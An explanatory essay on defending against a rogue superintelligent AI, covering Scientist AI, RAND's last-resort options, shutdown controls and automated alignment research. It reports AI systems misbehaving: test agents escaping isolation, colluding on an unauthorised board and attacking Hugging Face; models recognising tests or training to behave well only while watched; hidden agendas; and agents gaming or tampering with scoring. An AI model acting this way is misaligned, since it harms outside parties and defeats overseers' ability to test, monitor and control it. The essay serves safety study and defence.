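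Defensive agents also make mistakes. In a February 2026 paper, Zhuo and colleagues cite a best score of 22.3 per cent on SEC-bench, which tests whether agents can repair security flaws. Newer models may do much better, but an agent that installed bad repairs on thousands of live systems could still cause some of the damage the attacker wanted.

### Between advice and autonomy

A defender could act quickly in some situations without having the freedom to do whatever it judged best.

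One option is a narrow agent, which knows about a single field and can take only a few kinds of action. Bengio and his co-authors think such agents might be safe to operate if they were too limited to escape control. For example, an agent might know a lot about hospital networks but nothing about persuasion or biology, and its only possible action might be to disconnect a machine for 15 minutes. Developers could train it using the output of a more capable predictor. But a rogue AI could beat a narrow agent by doing something outside its field. Bengio and his co-authors also warn that several narrow AIs might collude.

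Connecting narrow agents to a superintelligent predictor would help with unfamiliar attacks, but it would make the system more like a general agent. The safety argument by Bengio and colleagues covers only a single predictor. They leave agents built on it, and groups of interacting predictors, to future work.

Another option is to approve certain powers in advance. A circuit breaker cuts the electricity automatically, and a person switches it back on later. Similarly, a hospital could let its defender disconnect a machine or cancel a password immediately, because staff can reverse both. It could require permission for anything permanent and for anything on another organisation's computers. An attacker might fake an infection on every machine so that the defender shuts down the hospital. To prevent this, the hospital could require a person's agreement before the defender disconnects more than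 5 per cent of its machines in an hour, but that would also slow the response to a real attack.

False alarms affect whether a power is worth approving in advance. Suppose 5 out of 100 alarms are real, a real attack does $10,000 of damage a minute, and wrongly disconnecting a machine costs $10,000. A person takes 30 minutes to check an alarm but is always right. An agent immediately disconnects the machine at every alarm.

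| Real attacks per 100 alarms | Cost of waiting for a person | Cost of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 | $990,000 |
| 5 | $1,500,000 | $950,000 |
| 20 | $6,000,000 | $800,000 |

With these invented figures, the hospital should wait for a person if only 1 alarm in 100 is real, and let the agent act if 5 or 20 in 100 are. A good predictor would make it safer to act at once because it would reduce false alarms. If a wrong action could kill people or start a war, acting at once would risk far more harm, and waiting would usually be better.

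A third possibility is for an agent to do most of the work and stop at set points for a human decision. Defenders could copy the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, which kept only a few critical decisions for people. Six decisions of an hour each would take up 2.5 per cent of a ten-day response. In an attack that lasted an hour, people would not have time for six such decisions and would have to make them in advance.

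A human decision is of little use if the person approves everything they are shown. Scientist AI could help by explaining its estimates and answering questions about them. The person would also need time to ask those questions and the authority to refuse approval.

### Which jobs need an agent

Preventing people from building a rogue AI seems to be the defensive task that least requires an agent. A predictor could examine electricity records and chip shipments to estimate which buildings contain a hidden data centre. Inspectors could then visit them, and governments could decide what to do. Training a large model usually takes weeks or months, so a delay of a few hours to consult people would rarely matter. A defender that shut down laboratories on its own judgement could make a serious mistake, such as attacking a harmless project or a nuclear power.

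Repairing weaknesses in the world's systems takes some agency but not much autonomy. Millions of systems need repairs, and narrow agents could install them much faster than people. Owners could try each repair on a few machines first and reverse it if something went wrong. Open models trail closed ones by four months, which gives the owners of well-run systems time for these checks. Neglected systems are a problem mainly because nobody is responsible for them, and a more autonomous AI would still need permission to change them.

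An agent is most needed for stopping a rogue AI that is already loose. If the AI copies itself to new machines within minutes, something has to disconnect those machines just as quickly. Narrow agents with pre-approved powers could do this on networks whose owners had installed them. People could make the slower decisions, such as whether to cut off a data centre in another country.

Even here, the fast agent may not have to be superintelligent. Narrow agents would be enough if the rogue AI kept using methods that their designers had foreseen, or changed its methods slowly enough for people to update the agents. They would fail if it kept inventing new attacks that spread before anyone could respond. A superintelligent predictor might recognise those attacks, but to stop them in time it would need the power to act on its own conclusions. The fourth premise is therefore most likely to be true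 if the rogue AI is fast, inventive and already spreading. People could still reduce the need for an autonomous defender by preparing before such an AI appeared.

### What LawZero has produced

The alternative to a superintelligent agent works only if someone can build a superintelligent predictor. Bengio is co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build one. It started with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio said LawZero would first demonstrate the method using open-source models, then try to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a system as large as the leading ones.

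In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem, but that his work at LawZero had since made him much more confident.

The main result so far is the formal safety argument that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026. They ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would add more than an acceptable amount of risk even behind its guardrail. They group possible predictors by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities, and show that

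P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share in a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

They argue that R is tiny because causing a large disaster would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users by wrongly approving 100 replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

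0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

They stress that this only gives a sense of scale, and that their theorem does not assume independence. They argue that C is small because training never rewards the predictor for how its answers affect the world, and so does not favour the dangerous combinations.

The argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues admit that nobody can calculate either number directly in practice. Researchers could disprove the claim about R by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find any would not prove it. The argument also covers only harms that require many errors or very large ones, while a defender might face decisions in which one modest mistake is enough to cause harm. For example, a guardrail might wrongly let an agent release a dangerous virus.

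LawZero announced the result in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. LawZero proposed experiments to test the assumptions and said it was also researching how to extend the predictor into an agent. The paper specifies what the system for separating facts from claims must do but does not give a finished method for doing it.

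In another experiment listed on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed a language model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by blanking out part of the activity or by adding random noise, and asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes blank out activity like this during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could notice in the same way that it is being trained. A model that noticed could behave well during training and then stop.

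In late November 2026, LawZero's research page described no working Scientist AI. The page also left out the July paper, so LawZero may have done more than it listed. But a predictor good enough to advise people on defending against a rogue ASI would have to be far more capable than the open models LawZero planned to start with, and would have to be ready before the rogue ASI was.

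## Defences that need no superintelligence

A rogue AI could appear before anyone had built a superintelligent predictor, and people would then have to fight it with weaker tools. They would probably try to shut it down first. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that there is no single off switch, because strong AI systems run across many computers. AI companies can switch off individual servers, and they are experimenting with software that spots suspicious behaviour, stops agents and cuts off the computers those agents use. These measures help only while the AI is on machines that a cooperative company controls, so defenders would be in most trouble if it had already spread around the world.

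### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for RAND, an American research organisation, assumes that a rogue AI can survive without human maintainers and is about to cause a catastrophe. It considers only measures that would work worldwide and that the United States could take alone at short notice. This excludes local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, so the results apply to the worst case and not to every rogue AI.

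The most violent measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes sudden high voltages in the wires and circuits below. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts,

enough to destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, so the same antenna inside would pick up only about 50 volts. Large data centres may have this kind of protection. Vermeer thinks nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

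A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. A more powerful bomb would not help much, because the strength of the pulse levels off. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150.

The atmosphere would also need time to recover between explosions, which would give the AI time to react.

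The pulses could wreck electricity grids that people need to survive and keep fighting the AI. An AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover first. Other nuclear powers might also think the United States was attacking them and fire back. Vermeer concludes that the pulses may not be a viable option. If the defenders know where the AI is running, they can cut the power there instead.

A global internet shutdown would do less physical damage. Its purpose would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating the copies it already had. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

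- The largest network companies could withdraw their routes. Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach, and if the largest ones all stopped at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The United States would need control of nearly all of these companies, and most of them are probably foreign.
- The operators of the root servers could switch them off. These servers are the top level of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most names would still work for about a day. The AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
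- Engineers could disconnect the exchanges where networks meet, along with the undersea cables. There are more than 1,500 exchanges and 600 cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and the most important cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the AI could still use satellites, private cables and connections within countries.

Any of these would interrupt payments, emergency services and the control systems of factories and power stations. They would also leave the AI running on the machines it had already reached, and people would have to find and remove it without the internet to organise the search.

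Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than pulses or a shutdown, although they are highly speculative. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto the machines the rogue AI was using and waste their computing power. Another, the hunter/killer AI, would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would have to break into other people's computers, and the vermin might be hard to get rid of afterwards. The vermin's makers could build in an off switch, but the rogue AI might find it.

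A hunter/killer AI would have to adapt as its opponent did. Vermeer suspects that people may be unable to both give it enough independence to win and keep it under control. Its main advantage would be computing power, since its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal any computing power it used.

Vermeer describes these tools as narrow AI with little or no agency, but a program that spreads from machine to machine, adapts to an enemy and decides what to delete is an agent. If it also had to match a superintelligence, it would itself be a protective superintelligence. His most promising measure is therefore poor evidence that people could defend themselves without one.

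Vermeer, however, concludes that governments should agree on their plans before a crisis. Each could then take smaller measures on its own territory, and the United States would not have to risk a drastic one.

### A cabinet exercise

RAND has also examined how officials might make these decisions. *Infinite Potential* describes a two-hour exercise that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four times, beginning in spring 2025. Each time, 11 to 14 people played the US president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

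The exercise began with a cyber attack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out. The agents were now spreading around the world and taking over factories.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a rogue AI could gain a lot by making its attack look Chinese.

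Some measures made sense no matter who was responsible. The participants would have strengthened the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolated suspect data centres and made plans to disable dangerous robots. But they doubted that the government could shut down particular systems quickly, and they did not know which ones to unplug first. Many of the robots might be imported, in which case foreign companies would have to help.

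They also asked for communications that the AI could not compromise, backups for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents could become that private channel. They disagreed about what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, but others feared that people would destroy machines the country needed to end the crisis.

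Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. This only weakly supports the second premise, because the exercise's designers had decided how far the agents would spread. The exercise is more informative about the government, which had no plan for such an attack. After a week, the participants found out who was responsible only because the organisers told them.

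### The attack on Hugging Face

Attribution took slightly longer when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report and Fortune. Small Wars Journal (2026) dates OpenAI's public statement to 22 July, eleven days after the attack began.

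The victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI, the agents' developer, connected them with it. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents, but the attack had been over for a week, so the containment could not have ended it.

METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents took part in the test. They were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

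Other organisations then reported problems too. Small Wars Journal lists Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Security, a company that was using a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli start-up, which may have accidentally left the test environment connected to the internet. If so, one supplier's mistake weakened the defences of three competitors. Buterin's argument for using different systems in different countries also applies to AI companies.

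The case is somewhat reassuring about ordinary defences. People without a superintelligence traced a large attack by cooperating agents, and OpenAI was still able to contain the agents. After further incidents, the company paused training of its most capable models.

An ASI that wanted to survive would be much harder to deal with. It would have a reason to delete the records that investigators rely on and to move to computers that its developer did not control. If its copies doubled every day, there would be

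2⁹ = 512

times as many after nine days. The July agents were trying to do well in a test, so their attack provides no evidence about how well people would cope with a system that was trying to outlast them. It does show that hundreds of agents can work together against an outside company before their developer realises it. An ASI would presumably be better at going unnoticed.

### Preparing before an attack

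Most research on rogue AI is about preventing it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) instead asks what people should do once they have lost control of an AI. He thinks the answer depends on whether the AI is working against them.

An AI emergency may arise because many AI systems are reacting to each other too fast for people to follow, as trading programs do in a sudden stock market crash. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, which would disconnect the systems until people had found the fault. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have similar safeguards. A circuit breaker should also disconnect everything if it fails, so that an attacker gains nothing by damaging it.

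If the AI is resisting, he recommends increasingly severe measures. The authorities would first isolate one system or data centre. They might then shut down parts of the network and groups of data centres. As a last resort, they would cut off electricity and industrial production over a wide area. That could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so he would reserve it for an AI that was about to take power from humanity.

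Gruetzemacher suggests using each level of response once the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the response would do. Taken literally, this rule would make the authorities wait too long. Suppose a regional shutdown costs $10 billion and the AI has so far done $1 billion of damage. If there is a 5 per cent chance it will go on to do $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $50 billion, so the shutdown is worth its cost even if it has only an even chance of working. The authorities should compare the damage a response would do with the damage it would prevent, because almost all the damage from a fast-growing threat is still to come.

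The AI could return after being contained. Gruetzemacher gives the example of an AI that hides pieces of itself on household devices, along with a program that follows the news and restarts the AI once people have restored the networks. He suggests bringing computers back in a restricted safe mode, and thinks hunter/killer AI would be more useful at this stage than during the emergency. Replacing the computers and network equipment would be the surest method, but he doubts anyone would do this unless the catastrophe had already been enormous.

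He also gives examples of equipment that would make containment easier:

- Large power stations and grids would have shutdown controls that people operate by hand and that no cyber attack could bypass. Restarting them would require two people to identify themselves in person.
- Robots would stop working unless they regularly received a new authorisation code from a system that people control. The robot's hardware would check the code, so changing its software would not help.

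With such codes, defenders would not have to find every robot the AI had captured. If the codes lasted 24 hours and people stopped issuing them, every robot that used them would stop within a day. That would include hospital robots, and the same shutdown would happen if the system that issued the codes failed. Older robots would not need the codes, and neither would robots built in a factory that the AI controlled.

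Leaders will be reluctant to cut the power if people would freeze or go hungry. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare food supplies, medical supply chains and backup electricity. He argues that an AI would be less likely to attack if it expected people to be willing to carry out a shutdown. Even if deterrence failed, the preparations would help people survive a shutdown.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes that governments rarely like to pay for protection against threats that may never materialise. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives them a more immediate reason to do so. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Jackson expects AI accidents to become normal, and thinks a country that recovers from them cheaply could eventually benefit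 more from AI than one that adopted it first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend investing in resilience instead of relying on winning a race. Backup systems could therefore pay for themselves even if no rogue ASI ever appeared.

Biological defences are useful against human attackers too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* mentions a network of rapid countermeasures spread around the country, in case the ability to make biological or chemical weapons becomes common. Defenders could also catch some weapons earlier. *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) argues for defensive AI that learns what normal activity looks like and flags exceptions, including malicious DNA designs.

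Suppose, for example, that laboratories place a million orders for DNA a year and ten are dangerous. A model that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless order in 1,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms. If each took an hour to check, one specialist could check them all in about six months. Unlike a cyber attack, a DNA order can wait for a human decision. But one dangerous order would still get through, and an ASI might design something that did not resemble any known threat. Clean air and rapid testing would then have to limit the damage.

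Response teams need to know when to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, in which analysts decide in advance which signs would precede an event and then watch for them. An unauthorised message board used by hundreds of test agents would be an obvious sign to include. A team would also need the authority to disconnect machines and a way to reach their owners at any hour. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) adds that governments should help protect model weights, which would give the teams fewer incidents to handle.

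### Would physical limits stop an ASI?

Gruetzemacher says people don't need to outsmart a superintelligence, because they can base their defences on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. He builds partly on *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, in which Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that any artificial superintelligence would still be subject to the constraints of computation, information theory and physics.

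Some limits really do apply to every mind. If a machine has chosen a six-digit code at random, an ASI with one guess has a one-in-a-million chance of getting it right, the same as anyone else. Longer keys make guessing hopeless. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need

3.4 × 10³⁸ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds,

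or about ten trillion years, to try them all. Similarly, no program can restore power through a switch that somebody has opened by hand and that only a hand can close.

But a limit blocks only one method of attack, and the defenders have to think of the others. An ASI would not have to guess the key if it could steal it, find a mistake in the software that checks it, or persuade somebody to hand it over. It might also find a shortcut for breaking the cipher, since mathematicians have not proved that the ciphers in common use have none. The open switch also stops being a defence if a person or a robot closes it.

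Gruetzemacher accepts much of this. His aim is to close off the reliable methods, so that the AI has to depend on uncertain ones such as persuading people. Requiring two people to agree can make persuasion much less likely to succeed. Suppose there are 500 power stations with two engineers each, and that an AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of persuading any given engineer to restart one. If either engineer can do it alone, the chance that the AI gets at least one station running is

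1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

If both engineers at a station have to agree, it is only about

500 × 0.001² = 0.05 per cent.

This assumes that the engineers decide independently. A convincing fake government order might fool both at once, and perhaps the engineers at every other station too. But an AI that approached them one by one would probably meet hundreds of refusals, and any engineer who refused could raise the alarm. Forcing an ASI to take such risks is useful even if some of its attempts would work.

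His examples also assume that today's secure systems would stay secure against a superintelligence. He says that experts would have to work out the technical details and that the list of necessary safeguards would never be finished. His framework leaves out how people would detect a rogue AI and confirm what it was, and he acknowledges that he says too little about international cooperation. These gaps are serious because a shutdown control is useless if nobody knows when to use it, or if the AI is running in a country without one.

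Stopping a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else probably does not always require another superintelligent agent, because the first is vulnerable while it depends on power stations that people run. *Option control* calls the opposing view the "need SI-agent to stop SI-agent" hypothesis.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop any ASI from doing harm would protect people from an ASI that obeyed a criminal, a rogue state or a power-hungry company, as well as from one that nobody controlled. Even publishing the weights of an ASI would no longer threaten humanity's survival. This is a good reason to try to build such defences, but the goal is demanding because they would have to work against every attacker and every kind of attack, including ones nobody had foreseen.

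### Early access for defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme aim to give defenders a head start with the strongest models. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, refuses advanced cyber requests. At launch, OpenAI said it planned to use Daybreak to widen access and loosen the model's cyber safeguards.

The number of flaws that defenders find with such a model is a poor measure of success. Somebody has to confirm each flaw and write a repair, and then the owners of the affected systems have to install it. If a model found 10,000 serious flaws, programmers repaired 60 per cent of them in time, and half of all owners installed each repair, then an average system would be safe from only

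10,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3,000

of the flaws. The other 7,000 would still be open when attackers obtained a model as good. Doubling the number of flaws found might not help, because the programmers would already have more than they could repair. Money for maintainers and automatic installation could do more good than a better model. A repair can also show attackers where the old flaw was, so owners who delay may be worse off than before.

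These programmes should therefore be judged by how many important systems have been patched by the time a comparable open model appears. Early access is less valuable against a rogue ASI, which might find flaws that the defenders' model missed. But the ASI would still have fewer easy ways in, and a harder attack is more likely to be noticed.

### Four layers

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton and co-authors of the book *AI Snake Oil*, think it is a mistake to look for one perfect defence. In September 2026 they proposed four layers, which the Hungarian news site Origo summarises:

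1. Developers try to give AI systems goals that do not conflict with human interests. Tests may miss a failure.
2. Developers limit what the system can do if its goals turn out to be wrong. They might keep it off the internet and have people monitor it.
3. Companies and operators of infrastructure use AI to detect and block attacks.
4. Everyone prepares to restore vital systems after an attack that succeeds.

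Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI could help give defenders the advantage in cyberspace. Their approach suits a world with many imperfect systems. If each of the first three layers independently stopped 90 per cent of dangerous incidents, one in 1,000 would get through all three.

But the layers are unlikely to be so independent. People who run a stolen model can ignore the first two, and with the same figures one in ten of their attacks would succeed. An ASI might also defeat several layers because it was more capable than their designers expected. If there were a 5 per cent chance that it could beat all three, the risk would be at least 5 per cent, however well the layers worked against weaker systems.

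The July attack got through three layers of defence. OpenAI's agents did something nobody wanted, escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face. The remaining layer was recovery, which limits the damage from an attack but can't prevent one, and would be no use after an attack that killed everyone. Barten and Martin still consider layered defence the most promising approach.

Layered defences would probably be enough against rogue agents like those of 2026, so the second premise is probably false for systems at that level. It is much more likely to be true of an ASI that has hidden for months and no longer needs anything that people control. In between, a lot depends on whether people notice the AI while they can still cut off its power, and whether they have prepared to do so. Manual shutdown controls and expiring robot codes would be worth having even if governments built a protective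 ASI, because people might need to use them against that ASI.

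## Whether a protective ASI could be made safe, and how anyone would know

People might need those shutdown controls because nobody yet knows how to build a safe protective ASI, or whether anyone can. *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* (Bengio et al., section 3.8.3) leaves open whether people could design an assuredly safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. It also raises the possibility that something fundamental makes this impossible, especially as the agent's computing power grows.

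Building an "assuredly" safe ASI is harder than building a safe one, because a design could be safe without anyone having good grounds to believe it. Its owners would then have to choose between switching on a system they could not show was safe and leaving it off while a rogue AI spread.

### Kinds of assurance

The strongest assurance of safety would be a mathematical proof. A mathematician can prove that a sorting program will put every possible list in order. But a proof covers only what somebody has defined exactly, and "does not harm people" has no exact definition. Engineers might prove that a defender will never send a command to a hospital's computers, but the defender could still harm patients by cutting off the hospital's electricity.

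A probabilistic assurance sets an upper limit on the chance of disaster. Bengio and colleagues published a formal argument of this kind in July 2026, which limits how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. Such arguments can cover systems too complicated for a full proof, but they depend on their assumptions. If an argument puts the risk at one in a million, and there is a 1 per cent chance that one of its assumptions is false, the real risk could be as high as about 1 per cent.

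Developers mostly have a test record, which is weaker than either. If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in similar situations less often than about 3/*n*. After 30,000 clean tests, the limit is

3 ÷ 30,000 = 1 in 10,000.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, worries about problems that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. A defender with such a problem could pass its tests and still fail 100 times in a million decisions.

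In other dangerous industries, engineers combine their evidence into a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The simplest safety case for an AI is that it isn't capable enough to do severe harm. The UK AI Security Institute has argued that testing their abilities is enough for existing models, because those models can't cause an irreversible loss of human control. That argument would fail for a protective ASI, which would need dangerous abilities to do its job. Its safety case would have to show that it had the right goals, or that people could reliably restrain it.

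### Tests that the system can recognise

A test record is worth much less if the system can tell when someone is testing it. Suppose experts think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new defender is dangerous. A safe defender would pass every test. A dangerous one would fail one test in ten, except that it behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The chance that the defender is dangerous after it has passed every test is then:

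| Share of tests a dangerous defender recognises | After 100 tests | After 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 340,000 | practically zero |
| 90% | 3.9% | 1 in 210,000 |
| 99% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If a protective ASI recognises every test, the testers learn nothing. They would need to know how often it recognises tests, which a capable system might hide. In September 2026 OpenAI suggested that developers track whether models recognise tests and set limits that would block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would help as long as models revealed whether they had recognised a test.

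A system can surprise its testers even if it isn't hiding anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says staff saw failures while trying out a model built for long tasks that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is a sensible way to learn about a model that people can switch off, but they might not survive an ASI's first failure.

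In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute point out that nobody can safely give a very capable AI the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it does. They say researchers must instead measure substitutes, such as honesty in an interview, and judge how much these reveal about the behaviour that matters.

### Using Scientist AI to find out

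Human researchers would probably need help to study systems more intelligent than themselves. If they asked an agent they could not trust for help, it might propose a design that served its own goals. Bengio and his co-authors give the example of code with a back door that people could not detect. They would rather use Scientist AI, which should have no goals of its own.

Scientist AI would treat the safety of superintelligent agents like any other scientific question, by proposing theories and experiments. One theory might be that capable agents always try to seize control of their rewards. Another might be that they do so only if training has rewarded smaller kinds of cheating. Researchers could reward minor cheating when training some small agents but not others, and see which theory better predicted the results.

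If the results were encouraging, the researchers would look for a path to superintelligence on which every step came with strong assurances, and they would stop if the next step had none. Nobody would build the agent until they had found such a path. Bengio and his co-authors suggest that Scientist AI itself, turned into an agent with its own guardrails, would be a good starting point. They expect this to give stronger guarantees than putting a guardrail around somebody else's agent, because the builders could also constrain how the agent works. But they say researchers still need to find out whether a guardrail can guarantee safety when an agent hides its goals.

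The research might show that no safe design is possible. That would be useful to know, because governments would have less reason to race to build a protective ASI if they believed none of them could control it.

### What the route assumes

The plan fails if Scientist AI has hidden goals. A predictor can't act directly, but people act on its answers. If training rewarded it for being accurate over many years, it might give answers that made the world easier to predict. Some questions also have more than one right answer, because the prediction affects the outcome. If people trust the predictor, customers will withdraw their money from a bank it expects to collapse, causing the collapse, but will leave their money there if it predicts that the bank will survive. Either forecast would prove correct, so a predictor with a hidden goal could choose the one that served its goal without losing accuracy.

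Bengio and his co-authors would keep the training objective independent of what happens in the world after an answer. Users could also ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which should leave only one correct forecast for the bank. But the imagined situation has to be possible, because under an impossible condition any probability is as valid as any other. They therefore want a guardrail to reject questions that assume something impossible, and perhaps also those that assume something extremely unlikely. This could hinder research on superintelligence, which is about situations unlike anything in the predictor's data.

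Bengio and his co-authors also think a hidden agenda would be unlikely to survive training. Scientist AI gives shorter theories a higher starting probability, so ten extra bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable at the start, and a detailed plan for taking over would need many more bits. Planning a takeover would also use computing power that the system needs for its forecasts. In practice, however, the system would be a neural network that only approximates this weighing of theories. They accept that researchers need to understand the threat better.

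The method also has to work at the scale of a superintelligence. In theory, the predictor's answers approach the correct probabilities as its computing power grows without limit, but a real predictor could miss an important theory. Bengio and his co-authors compare such a predictor to a visually impaired person looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The person might find many, but could not be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot on the map.

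Suppose the theories the predictor has found imply a 1 per cent chance that a proposed defender will attack people. It has missed a theory that deserves a fifth of the total weight and puts the chance at 50 per cent. The correct answer is

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108

or about 11 per cent, but the predictor reports 1 per cent. To reduce such errors, its builders would give it every theory that scientists have already proposed and use stricter safety limits where its estimates were uncertain. Neither precaution would reliably help with a theory that nobody had thought of. Because no superintelligent agent has ever existed, there may be several.

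The builders would also have to be patient. *But how likely are we to create a dangerous paperclipper* notes that the owners of a question-answering AI would be tempted to let it act on its own because it would achieve more that way. Trading programs already trade too quickly for people to approve each trade. A company with a superintelligent predictor and impatient investors might turn it into an agent long before anyone had finished using it to study whether agents can be safe.

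### Letting agents do the research

Scientist AI does not exist yet, and AI companies are already trying the approach it was meant to replace. Bowkis and colleagues describe a leading proposal for aligning an ASI, in which AI agents do more and more of the alignment research. Each generation of agents would help align the next and check that it was safe.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried part of this. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already have tests for, including deception, flattery, power seeking and leaking private information. For each behaviour, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce it and tried them on a small open model. The agents could read each other's results and had up to 48 hours. Each method could use one chip for about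 half an hour. A separate program scored the trained models and disqualified any method that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The agents never saw the test questions, and each behaviour had one test they didn't know about. On all ten of these hidden tests, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

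For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours designing a method. Their methods covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the people were paid $150 an hour, so agents could supply far more ideas for the same money.

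Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model could help align a slightly more capable one. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. This is encouraging for plans to reach a safe ASI in small steps, but Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise scores on the same kind of audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

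A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent) as cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated the tests in their training data or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. But they say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more determined to score highly might tamper with the scoring.

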